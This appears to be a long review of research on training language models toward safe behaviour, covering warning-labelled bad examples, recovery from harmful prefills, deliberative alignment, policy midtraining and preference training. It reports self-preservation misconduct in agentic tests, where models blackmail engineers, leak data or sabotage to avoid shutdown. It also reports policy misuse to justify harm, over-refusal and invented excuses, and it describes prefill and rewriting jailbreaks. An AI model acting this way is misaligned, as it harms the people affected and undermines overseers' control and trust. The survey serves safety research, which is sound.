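Textbooks often show a mistake with a label telling readers not to copy it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether this works on language models, using computer code with security flaws. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on several kinds of material, each mixed with clean code. The test prompts were requests for programs, such as database queries and login checks, that could easily contain such flaws.

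| Training material | Outputs with flawed code |
|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 16.7% |
| Flawed code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Flawed code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Indirect references, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra clean code only | 10.0% |

The warnings gave almost no protection. Every output from the model trained on them contained the warning, so the model had learned to write the warning and then the code it warned against.

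The training loss encourages exactly this. For a request x, a warning w and flawed code c, the loss is

−log p(w, c | x) = −log p(w | x) − log p(c | x, w).

Training reduces both terms of the loss, which makes the model more likely to write the warning and more likely to write the flawed code after it. Nothing in the loss rewards leaving the code out.

Enkhbayar's explanation is that the model uses the same internal features to describe a flaw and to produce it. In a different model, Gemma 2 2B, one feature linked to code execution was at least seven times as active when the model wrote flawed code, with or without a warning, as when it wrote safe code. But flawed code was present in both the warned and unwarned cases, so it isn't surprising that they shared a feature.

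The study is small. It has one author, covers only code, and uses no model larger than 3 billion parameters. Larger models might make better use of warnings. All six rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 outputs per condition. If so, the gap between training with and without warnings is only two outputs, and the increase after reading prose is five. Both differences could easily be chance, but the jump from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too big for that.

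### A marker with a learned meaning

In Enkhbayar's experiment, the warning was part of the text the model learned to write. A developer can instead put a marker in the system prompt during training and leave it out when people use the model. If the model connects the bad behavior with the marker, it may behave well when the marker is absent.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried this with a token that had no previous meaning. Before post-training, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens of machine-written documents about AI systems with a "quarantine" mode, which the token names. In the documents, the systems behave badly in this mode so that researchers can study the behavior, and behave normally outside it.

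After ordinary instruction training, the team fine-tuned the model on 18,447 conversations in which the assistant gives dangerous advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. A marker in the system prompt told the model that it was in the special mode. When tested without the marker, the model misbehaved on 21% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model that had not seen the documents. On six broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. Using the marker without first training on the documents did not help.

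So a learned marker can do something that Enkhbayar's warnings did not, but an instruction in plain English worked at least as well. The team trained the model with a system prompt describing it as an assistant that deliberately gives harmful advice, then removed the prompt for testing. The model gave less dangerous advice than with the learned marker and did about equally well on the broader tests. The two studies used very different models and material, but the most likely reason their results differed is that O'Brien's labels were in an input that the developer could remove, and that the model understood them.

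The marker was also unreliable. Telling the model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode", without the token, raised the rate of dangerous advice from 21% to 51%, which removed the protection. Saying "sandbox mode" raised it to 38%. The same recipe did not work on a 30-billion-parameter model, and with six times as many documents the rate was 38%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that, with so many examples, the bad behavior may have become more salient to the model than the condition attached to it.

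The model gave no dangerous advice in response to the same questions before it was fine-tuned on such advice. A developer who can remove these examples should therefore remove them rather than mark them. Marking makes sense when the bad examples also teach something useful and developers can't separate the useful part from the bad.

Maini and colleagues scattered a warning token through harmful web pages during pretraining, then used the token to detect harmful output. As the trained model wrote a reply, a search procedure looked one token ahead and discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to produce the warning token. After later training on mathematics, attacks succeeded about 8% of the time against a model that had seen the token in pretraining and about 30% of the time against one that had seen it only in instruction tuning. The second model had standard pretraining,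 so part of the gap may come from the team's other changes to the first model's pretraining text.

### Recovering from a bad beginning

Training on refusals alone leaves a model vulnerable to an attacker who can force its first words. If h is a harmful answer and h₁ is its first token, the probability of the whole answer is

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can make this probability almost zero by reducing only the first factor.

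Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, showed that the safety training of models at the time largely depended on the first few tokens of a reply. Llama 2 7B Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

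To fix this, they built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request. The other half, they first inserted 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They computed the loss only on the refusal. Some of the resulting texts are strange, such as bomb instructions that break off after a few words and turn into an apology. People rarely write anything like this, which is one reason ordinary training data doesn't teach models to stop partway through a harmful answer.

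After this training, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with five supplied tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40. On the same set of requests, the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. General quality was only slightly lower. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break the model's refusals.

So few examples may be enough because the model's hidden states already distinguish harmful text from harmless text. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that the two became easier to tell apart as a reply went on, provided that the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn partway through the reply and read the hidden state there. Recovery training may teach the model to act on this distinction.

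Other methods teach a model to write a special "reset" token and then refuse. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes these methods as typically masking the harmful segment too. Preference training can also affect later parts of a reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of this training suppressed harmful text at token positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as the ordinary version, but the staged version needs harmful replies as rejected answers.

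### Bad reasoning as a starting point

Reasoning models can also go wrong in the reasoning they write before replying. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used reinforcement learning to apply recovery training to this reasoning. They started the model's reasoning with an unsafe passage from another model for some harmful requests, and with reasoning that leaned towards refusal for some harmless ones. The model then continued from there and was rewarded only for a good final answer. Training used only the tokens the model wrote after the supplied passage.

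With these openings, safety scores were on average 12.3% higher on direct harmful requests and 21.0% higher on jailbreaks than after the same kind of reinforcement learning without them, and helpfulness scores on harmless requests were 7.8% higher. The half of the method that uses harmless requests needs no forbidden text, because overcautious reasoning is wrong but permitted.

The openings in that method are fixed in advance and come from other models. *Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a model to recover from its own failures. During training, a second model checks each token of the reasoning. When the reasoning becomes unsafe, the method cuts it at the first unsafe token and stores the part up to there. The model later starts again from that point and earns a reward if it reaches a safe answer. The store has a fixed size and drops its oldest entries, so its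 contents reflect the model's current mistakes.

The table compares this with other training methods for two reasoning models. For each model, the first figure is the percentage of safe replies to direct harmful requests (HarmBench), the second is the percentage of safe replies to jailbreaks (Fortress), and the third is the percentage of harmless XSTest requests the model answered.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B: direct / jailbreak / harmless | Qwen3 8B: direct / jailbreak / harmless |
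|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 / 49.6 / 91.2 | 63.3 / 48.9 / 98.8 |
| Safe replies only (STAR-1) | 92.4 / 69.0 / 73.6 | 98.3 / 72.9 / 87.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, no bad openings | 86.1 / 66.4 / 95.2 | 89.0 / 62.7 / 98.5 |
| Fixed bad openings (Peng's method) | 86.9 / 69.5 / 94.0 | 84.7 / 62.5 / 96.2 |
| The model's own bad openings (Self-ReSET) | 85.1 / 82.4 / 96.4 | 98.1 / 77.2 / 96.4 |

Against direct harmful requests, training on STAR-1's 1,000 safe replies worked at least as well as any other method, though the trained models refused more harmless requests. Practising recovery has an advantage against jailbreaks. The fairest comparison is with reinforcement learning that used the same requests and rewards but no bad openings. Against that baseline, starting from the model's own mistakes raised safety on Fortress by 16 points for one model and 14.5 for the other, with little change in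 over-refusal.

Zhang and colleagues found that fixed bad openings helped much less than in Peng's own experiments, and did not help Qwen3 8B at all. They argue that openings from another model don't resemble the mistakes a stronger model makes. With their own method, DeepSeek 7B recovered only 23.5% of the time when given unsafe reasoning that played down the harm step by step, though no other training method got it above 3%.

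An advantage of Self-ReSET for developers who want to avoid forbidden text is that it stores reasoning only up to the first unsafe token, and only temporarily, whereas Qi's method keeps whole harmful answers and cuts its openings from them. But both methods require a model to generate the harmful text.

### Training on the critique itself

Constitutional AI discards its critiques, but Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained models to write very short ones. They split each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, had a small classifier judge each segment, and inserted the verdict after it. The verdict was either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an "Unsafe" verdict they also added the end-of-text token, so that the model would learn to stop there. They then fine-tuned the model on replies with the same kind of verdicts.

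An "Unsafe" verdict resembles Enkhbayar's warnings, but it comes after the bad text. A warning before flawed code makes the code a likely continuation, whereas here harmful text is likely to be followed by a verdict, after which the output ends. The method still doesn't keep harmful web text out of pretraining, and a model may write up to a segment of harmful text before judging it.

The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens this way. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe replies, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned to write verdicts only in post-training, though it also wrongly flagged slightly more safe ones. It resisted supplied harmful openings better than both a model with ordinary safety training and the safety-pretrained model of Maini and colleagues.

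A provider could make the model more resistant to harmful fine-tuning by mixing a few of its own examples into a customer's training data and making every reply begin with a verdict. Together, these precautions cut attack success from 79.5% to 7%. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave the precautions out, so verdicts offer little protection for an open model.

### Can a description replace the error?

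Describing a mistake in words would avoid most of these problems, and Maini's rewritten web pages suggest that it can work. *InvThink* (2025) applies the idea to replies. Before it answers, the model lists possible harms, their consequences and ways to prevent them, so nobody needs to write the dangerous answer first. For a question about mixing cleaning products, it might note that some combinations release toxic gas and that the answer should warn against them.

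Li, Tang and colleagues found a case in which description failed. They built an artificial world of drugs and outcomes in which a model may say what a drug does, including its side effects, but may not name a drug that will cause a given harm. For example, it may say "Drug B leads to heart failure" but not "heart failure can be caused by drug B." They trained small models from scratch on different versions of the text, gave them the same kind of refusal training, and then attacked them by supplying the start of the reply.

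| Pretraining text | Attack success | Accuracy on permitted questions |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 73.5% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten as descriptions of dangerous behavior | 43.0% | – |
| Everything about harmful outcomes removed | Near zero | 53.9% |
| Forbidden statements removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 75.0% |

Removing the forbidden statements was not enough, because the model could infer the forbidden answer from the permitted fact about side effects. Rewriting the statements did worse than removing them, probably because a description of the danger can still connect the drug with the harm, which is all an attacker needs. The experiment used a very simple world and models with only 135 million parameters, but the same problem arises with real chemicals.

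Whether a description can replace an example of a violation depends on what the policy forbids. If it forbids conduct, such as insulting or deceiving people, a writer can describe the conduct and explain what is wrong with it without engaging in it. If it forbids a piece of information, a description that includes the information is no safer than the example, and one that leaves it out may be too vague to show where the boundary is.

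Recovery is harder to teach by description, because the model has to practise continuing from a bad beginning. Prefilled fine-tuning avoids forbidden text by using a harmless beginning such as "Sure, here is how", which would stop the simplest attacks. It is less likely to help a model that is already 40 tokens into a forbidden recipe, or one whose own reasoning has gradually led it toward complying.

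## Written policies and the reasons behind them

In Constitutional AI, written principles guide the revision of replies, but the model trained on the revised replies is never shown the principles and has to infer them from thousands of examples. Developers have since trained models on the policy itself in two ways. In one, the model reasons about the policy before each reply. In the other, it trains on articles, reports and stories about the policy, usually before it learns to answer users. Both methods could in principle teach a boundary without examples of anyone crossing it.

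### Reasoning from the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained o1 and its other early reasoning models. OpenAI argued that a model which learns only from labelled examples has to work backwards from them to the rules, which takes a lot of data and often puts the boundary in the wrong place. The supervised stage of its method has five steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
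2. For each safety-related request, it puts the relevant part of the policy into the system prompt.
3. The model writes its reasoning, which refers to the policy, and then an answer.
4. A grader that can also read the policy scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
5. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining requests, reasoning and answers.

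If s is the policy text, x the request, c the reasoning and y the answer, then training on these samples (leaving the filter aside) minimises

Eₓ [ KL( p₀(c, y | s, x) ‖ p_θ(c, y | x) ) ],

where p₀ is the model that wrote the samples and p_θ is the model in training. KL is the divergence that López-Ávila and colleagues used to preserve harmless answers. Here p₀ has the policy in its prompt and p_θ does not, so p_θ can close the gap only by storing the policy's effect in its parameters. Researchers call this context distillation.

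In OpenAI's published example, the user disguises a request with a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to reveal the decoded message. In its reasoning, the model decodes a question about taking untraceable payments for a pornographic site so that the police can't find the owner. It reasons that the site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggests a crime, so it applies the rule against helping people break the law and refuses.

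Reflection's more recent recipe is similar, except that Reflection rewrote the reasoning to remove recitations of the policy. OpenAI deliberately kept them because they teach the model the rules. Both recipes rely on the grader to catch any reply that complies with a harmful request.

According to OpenAI, o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and rival models of the time and refused fewer harmless requests. Those results are for the finished model, which had also been trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that applies the policy, so they don't show how much the supervised stage contributed.

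### What a student keeps from before

Several later teams had a strong reasoning model write the examples and trained a weaker model on them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* with seven teacher models and six student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They took their harmful requests from the pool of about 41,000 that Wang and colleagues had narrowed down to make STAR-1.

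Larger teacher models wrote fewer harmful replies, but their students were not reliably safer. Small teachers damaged the students' general ability. The 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its score on general tests after training on the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students also failed inconsistently. When the researchers sampled eight replies to each harmful request, students replied safely more than half the time to many of the requests they had failed on. To find out where the unsafe replies came from, the researchers compared each student with its version from before the training. The two versions' predictions and last-token hidden states were more similar on unsafe replies than on safe ones. Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that unsafe replies come from old behavior that the training did not fully replace.

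They then used this to choose, from eight sampled replies, the one whose hidden state was least like the old model's. Attack success fell by an average of 28%, 31% and 35% on three sets of harmful requests. In students that had gone on to reinforcement learning, it fell by 22%, 35% and 48%, so the old behavior evidently survives that stage. The selection reduced scores by about 8% on mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, which is more than the "minimal" loss mentioned in the paper's summary. It could also favor refusals of harmless requests, which neither test would reveal.

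### Long lists of rules and worked cases

Few studies of this method measure both the unsafe-response rate and over-refusal. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, while testing how detailed the policy should be. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and a reasoning model, Deepthought 8B, on about 500 harmful requests with three kinds of reply. The first was a stock refusal. The second contained reasoning about a detailed list of rules for the relevant type of harm. The third contained reasoning about a short policy, such as an instruction to respect social norms and the law, together with a few example cases.

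The table shows how often two kinds of jailbreak succeeded. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting the request until it works. In PAP, the attacker wraps the request in a misleading justification.

| Training replies | Llama: PAIR | Llama: PAP | Deepthought: PAIR | Deepthought: PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 19% | 84% | 49% |
| Stock refusals | 37% | 9% | 51% | 6% |
| Reasoning about detailed rules | 38% | 15% | 80% | 40% |
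| Reasoning about short rules and cases | 30% | 12% | 79% | 31% |

The short rules with cases beat the detailed rules in every column and also left the models more helpful on harmless requests. With the cases, Llama answered 85% of the harmless XSTest requests, down from 88% before training, and Deepthought answered 87%, down from 89%. Stock refusals gave the most protection in three of the four columns but made the models much less helpful. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules encourages the model to match requests against the list, so it refuses harmless requests that contain a listed word and misses harms that the list leaves out. However, the version with cases also has fewer rules, so their comparison changes two things at once.

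Inspection of the case-based training data showed that some of the reasoning was flawed and ended in compliance with a harmful request. The dataset therefore included forbidden text as a training target, though it was small enough for one person to read in a day.

Showing a model the policy without any training can make it less safe. Adding the detailed rules to Llama 3 8B's prompt, with an instruction to reason about them, raised the success rate of PAIR attacks from 44% to 78%. Adding the short rules and cases raised it to 72%. Deepthought, which already reasons before answering, became safer with either prompt. Llama 3 may have become less safe because the instruction to reason first displaces the opening words of its response. Qi and colleagues found in Llama 2 that refusals often depend on those words.

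### Identical examples, different values

Examples of good behavior, with or without reasoning, usually fit more than one underlying principle. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tried to control which principle a model learns by adding a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on varied machine-written documents that discuss its policy and the reasons for it. Fine-tuning then uses ordinary examples of following the policy.

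They demonstrated the effect by training on conversations in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could hold these preferences because they favor affordable things, because they favor American things, or for no further reason. The team wrote a policy for each of the first two explanations and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each policy. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations.

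The two models generalized differently. The one whose documents were about affordability preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, topics the conversations never mentioned. The one whose documents were about America took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

This is a small version of Gold's problem, and a description solved it without examples of the wrong preference. But a model has little reason to resist learning a preference about cheese.

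### From cheese to misconduct by agents

The more realistic test concerned agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes a harmful action to protect itself or its goals. The model handles a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a policy for this test. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single exchanges with a user, without email or tools.

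| Training | Qwen2.5 32B: misconduct | Qwen3 32B: misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor examples | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a baseline modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment. Documents also helped when the examples contained no reasoning, and that combination beat examples with reasoning but no documents on both models. This matters to developers who prefer not to train directly on a model's reasoning because they want to monitor it for signs of bad intent.

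The team kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach the same rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer without reasoning and 10 times fewer with it. These ratios don't count the resources needed to write the documents and train on them, and they come from one training run per setting.

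The advantage disappeared for Qwen3 with the largest sets of reasoned examples, where misconduct was close to zero with or without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining might add little to large-scale reasoning training, although a test on which models score almost perfectly either way can't show whether midtraining still helps. A company that already trains on tens of thousands of reasoned examples has less to gain from midtraining than the headline figures suggest.

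The stages also didn't follow the standard order. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of its authors explains that the models in the agentic tests had already gone through instruction training before they were trained on the documents. The team wanted to see whether the method would work on models like those in commercial use. Another commenter worried that a model that already has an identity might treat the documents as describing a role it is expected to play. The published results don't test for this.

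### Rules, subrules and reasons

Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies heavily on explanation, while OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on explicit rules. Supporters of explanation argue that a model that understands a rule's purpose can work out what to do in cases the rule doesn't mention. Critics respond that values are vague and that more rules would cover more cases.

Li, Wichers and colleagues compared the two approaches using three policies with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind each rule, and the third instead added detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but the explanations did more to prevent "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with bare rules, 12% with subrules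 and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

In a later study, *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found almost no benefit from giving reasons. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions that shared five rules, including a rule against helping anyone cause serious harm. One constitution gave no reasons. In another, the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. For instance, the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI.

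When the researchers asked the models about their choices, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But the models behaved similarly. On a test of agentic misalignment, the model with American reasons misbehaved about as often as the original gpt-oss-20b, and the other two somewhat more often. After further training that rewarded breaking the rules, all three often argued that a rule did not apply to the case, which closely resembles policy misuse.

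Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, so small differences could be chance. The reasons they used were also unusual. The idea that harm would damage trust in American AI explains why a company might want the rule but does little to help the model decide whether a particular request is harmful. The earlier study used explanations written individually for each rule. Reasons may help only when they show the model how to apply a rule to a new case, but neither study tested this.

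### Why correct conduct was not enough for Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to remove the same kind of misconduct from its own models. In 2025 tests that used fictional scenarios, models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The team considered whether some part of training had rewarded such behavior and concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. When the model faced a dilemma while acting as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

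To train on similar dilemmas, the team had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, for instance by sabotaging a rival AI. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant behaved properly. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these lowered its average rate of misconduct from 22% to 15% on three tests covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. About two thirds of the misconduct remained, even though every example showed the right conduct in a situation very like the tests.

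The team then produced new replies, using a system prompt to instruct the model to think carefully about its role, to oppose deception, and to argue openly against unjust rules but leave final decisions to people. They removed this instruction before training, as in deliberative alignment. The new replies discussed the assistant's ethical obligations at greater length, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1%.

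The difference is subtle in the published excerpts, where the assistant decides against the unethical option both with and without the instruction. Without the instruction, it mostly weighs its goals and adds that sabotage would compromise its integrity. With the instruction, it points out that changing performance data would be falsification, criticises the unfair measure that created the temptation, and looks for a proper way to object. All of this appears in the visible reply because the team had switched off the model's separate reasoning.

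Kutasov and colleagues infer that a model learns more from admirable reasoning than from correct actions alone. Their experiment strongly supports the weaker claim that the content of a safe reply matters a great deal. It is less decisive about reasoning, because the instruction also made the assistant more deferential and more open. The results were similar when every dataset had 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the gap.

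### Advice instead of temptation

In the most efficient dataset, the user faces the dilemma, not the assistant. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and asks the assistant for advice. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of the test-like dilemmas.

In one published example, the user designs security for a power grid. Staff must approve any automated defence that would affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks whether to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what went wrong when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers in 2019, and suggests automating small, reversible actions while keeping people in charge of larger ones.

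To produce such conversations, the team first divided the constitution into sections and had Claude devise a moderately high-stakes problem for each. Claude drafted the user's message and then revised it, for example by removing self-introductions with a name and background that a real user would leave out. Next, the model was instructed to follow the constitution and wrote a reply. Finally, Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit that section better.

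The final rewrite was essential. Without it, the misconduct rate after training was 19%, close to the original 22%, compared with about 1% for the full pipeline. Skipping the step that improved the user's message raised the rate only to 2%, which is within the margin of error. The advice format achieved very little by itself, so a developer who copied it without the careful rewriting would probably see little improvement.

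The rewrite resembles the revision step in Constitutional AI, but the draft is much less dangerous because it comes from a safety-trained model that was told to follow the constitution. The rewrite therefore mostly turns an acceptable reply into a better one. The test-like dilemmas are more dangerous, because the model sometimes takes the unethical option and a judge has to remove those transcripts.

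Anthropic also ran automated audits for misbehavior, covering a much wider range of situations than the three tests. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behavior, ahead of those trained on the small and large sets of dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model, showed the same weakness on a larger scale. Anthropic had trained it on the dilemmas, and its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations unlike that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore make the test useless without fixing most of the problem.

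### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, much as in model spec midtraining. They asked Claude for about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, then split each type into narrower ones, such as a French podcast known for doubting AI progress. Claude wrote documents of each kind with the constitution in its prompt. A new instance of Claude rewrote them, and a scoring step removed those that still conflicted with the constitution.

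The instructions called for varied opinions, including criticism of the constitution, but prohibited any example of a model acting against it, on the grounds that Claude could learn that this is how it behaves. This is the strictest recipe so far for keeping out forbidden conduct. It is meant to satisfy "never in the dataset" and comes close to "never generated", but some drafts fail, which is why there is a scoring step. In the documents of Tice and colleagues, by contrast, the well-behaved AI systems often considered the bad action before rejecting it.

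Models learned more facts about the constitution from documents than from conversations with the same content. The team made the conversations by converting each set of documents into questions from a user, with the information in the assistant's answers. They think documents worked better because models usually learn facts from documents, whereas the conversations might teach a model that the assistant makes things up when someone asks about this subject.

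Adding about 12,000 fictional stories to the documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. Some stories showed an AI acting in line with the constitution, and others had a narrator describe how a character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a hard conversation. Few of the stories related to blackmail. A large, well-built mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models started from a pretrained base and had only general fine-tuning afterwards, so the 19% isn't comparable with the 1% achieved with advice in a finished Claude model.

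The improvement lasted through later training. The team used reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior to train four versions of a smaller Claude model. The three that had already been trained on the documents stayed ahead of the fourth. This is a mild test, because the rewards encouraged the same behavior as the documents. The team also found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so the documents had not fully become part of the model's own character.

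### Tools that the model never needs

A much simpler change also helped. Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning tasks for harmlessness were chats containing a harmful request or jailbreak, with little or no system prompt. The team kept the same requests but added descriptions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of the prompts described situations that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful for the task, and every conversation still included a person.

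Models trained on a mixture of these tasks and ordinary ones improved faster on the tests of agentic misconduct. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* says that misalignment fell "substantially", while the results section describes a small but significant gain in the speed of improvement. Even a small gain is useful when it requires no new requests or replies. The gain also suggests that part of what looked like a failure of values was a failure to apply safety training to conversations that contained tools.

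### When a rule appears only in a description

Other teams have had more trouble with training on documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages. The dispatchers are supposed to choose crews according to a charter, but they could also choose the cheapest. The researchers trained a model on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favor the cheaper crew, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still explained and endorsed the charter in conversation about as readily as before.

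Baines and colleagues also tested models on the two charter clauses, out of seven, that appeared in the documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. A model that had read the documents made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not. In a second, smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank further when the researchers removed worked examples of those two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions. They ran most settings only once, but the results suggest that descriptions need accompanying examples. Those examples can all show permitted behavior, so the finding does not justify adding examples of violations.

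OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a clearer failure. The company trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the documents that Tice and colleagues had published. After reasoning training, the effects had largely faded in realistic chats, and in tests of agents there was no clear difference between training on documents that showed good AI behavior and training on ones that showed bad behavior. But these documents were fictional scenarios about AI systems in general, not discussions of the model's own policy, and no safety examples followed them. The negative result is therefore weak evidence against the combination that Li, Wichers and colleagues recommend.

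Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) comes closer to that combination. Fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on example conversations improved it on all four tests of alignment. Training on documents helped on most of them, but only after weeks of attempts that often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the desired traits when asked but did not show them in conversation.

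### Conduct, refusal and over-refusal

The most impressive results, drops from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 22% to about 1% in Claude, measure what a model does as an agent when it has a motive to misbehave, not whether it refuses a user who asks for a dangerous recipe. In the blackmail tests, nobody requests the harmful act, and almost any ethical reasoning would rule it out. A chemistry question may be hard because the model has to judge how much detail the policy allows, and good ethical reasoning is less likely to settle that.

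There is some evidence on harmful requests. Before any training that rewarded breaking the rules, Khursheed and colleagues' models gave fewer harmful answers than the original gpt-oss-20b to requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original gave harmful answers only 8% of the time, so there was little room to improve. Jin and colleagues made a more direct comparison, but it covered two small models and did not involve training on documents.

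Kutasov and colleagues see their methods as supplementing good reinforcement learning, not replacing it, and don't expect them to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. They tested a limited set of scenarios, mostly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies may get different results. They also don't fully understand why the documents work.

Neither they nor Li, Wichers and colleagues report over-refusal rates for these methods. Anthropic was aware of the problem and warned in its instructions for rewriting documents that refusing to engage with an ambiguous situation is often worse. But an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on a test of misconduct. When Google DeepMind used synthetic conversations that contained no tool calls, the model became worse at using tools and sometimes invented an excuse, which could count as a principled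 refusal on some tests.

Google DeepMind also found that good examples can teach a model to overdo a behavior. The team wrote examples to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Every example paired an unclear request with a clarifying question, so the model could reduce its loss by always asking one. Similarly, a dataset in which the assistant always finds an ethical problem could produce a model that finds one in everything. Mixing in ordinary fine-tuning data helped prevent this kind of overuse, just as adding harmless requests does for a set of refusals.

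## Rejected answers in preference training

The rejected reply in a preference pair shows a model what to avoid, which a safe reply alone does not. When the request is harmful, the rejected reply is usually a harmful answer. Including it brings the training data closer to what Gold called an informant, a source of both positive and negative examples. Training makes the model less likely to produce this text, unlike the flawed code that Enkhbayar placed behind warnings. But a person or a model still has to write the harmful answer, and it stays in the dataset. A developer who objects to this can build pairs from permitted replies only, or train without pairs.

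### How the rejected reply enters the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the reward models and reinforcement learning that Meta used for Llama 2 and train the model directly on the pairs. For a request x with preferred reply y⁺ and rejected reply y⁻, direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises

−log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] ).

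As before, π_θ is the model in training and π₀ is its frozen copy. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the copy.

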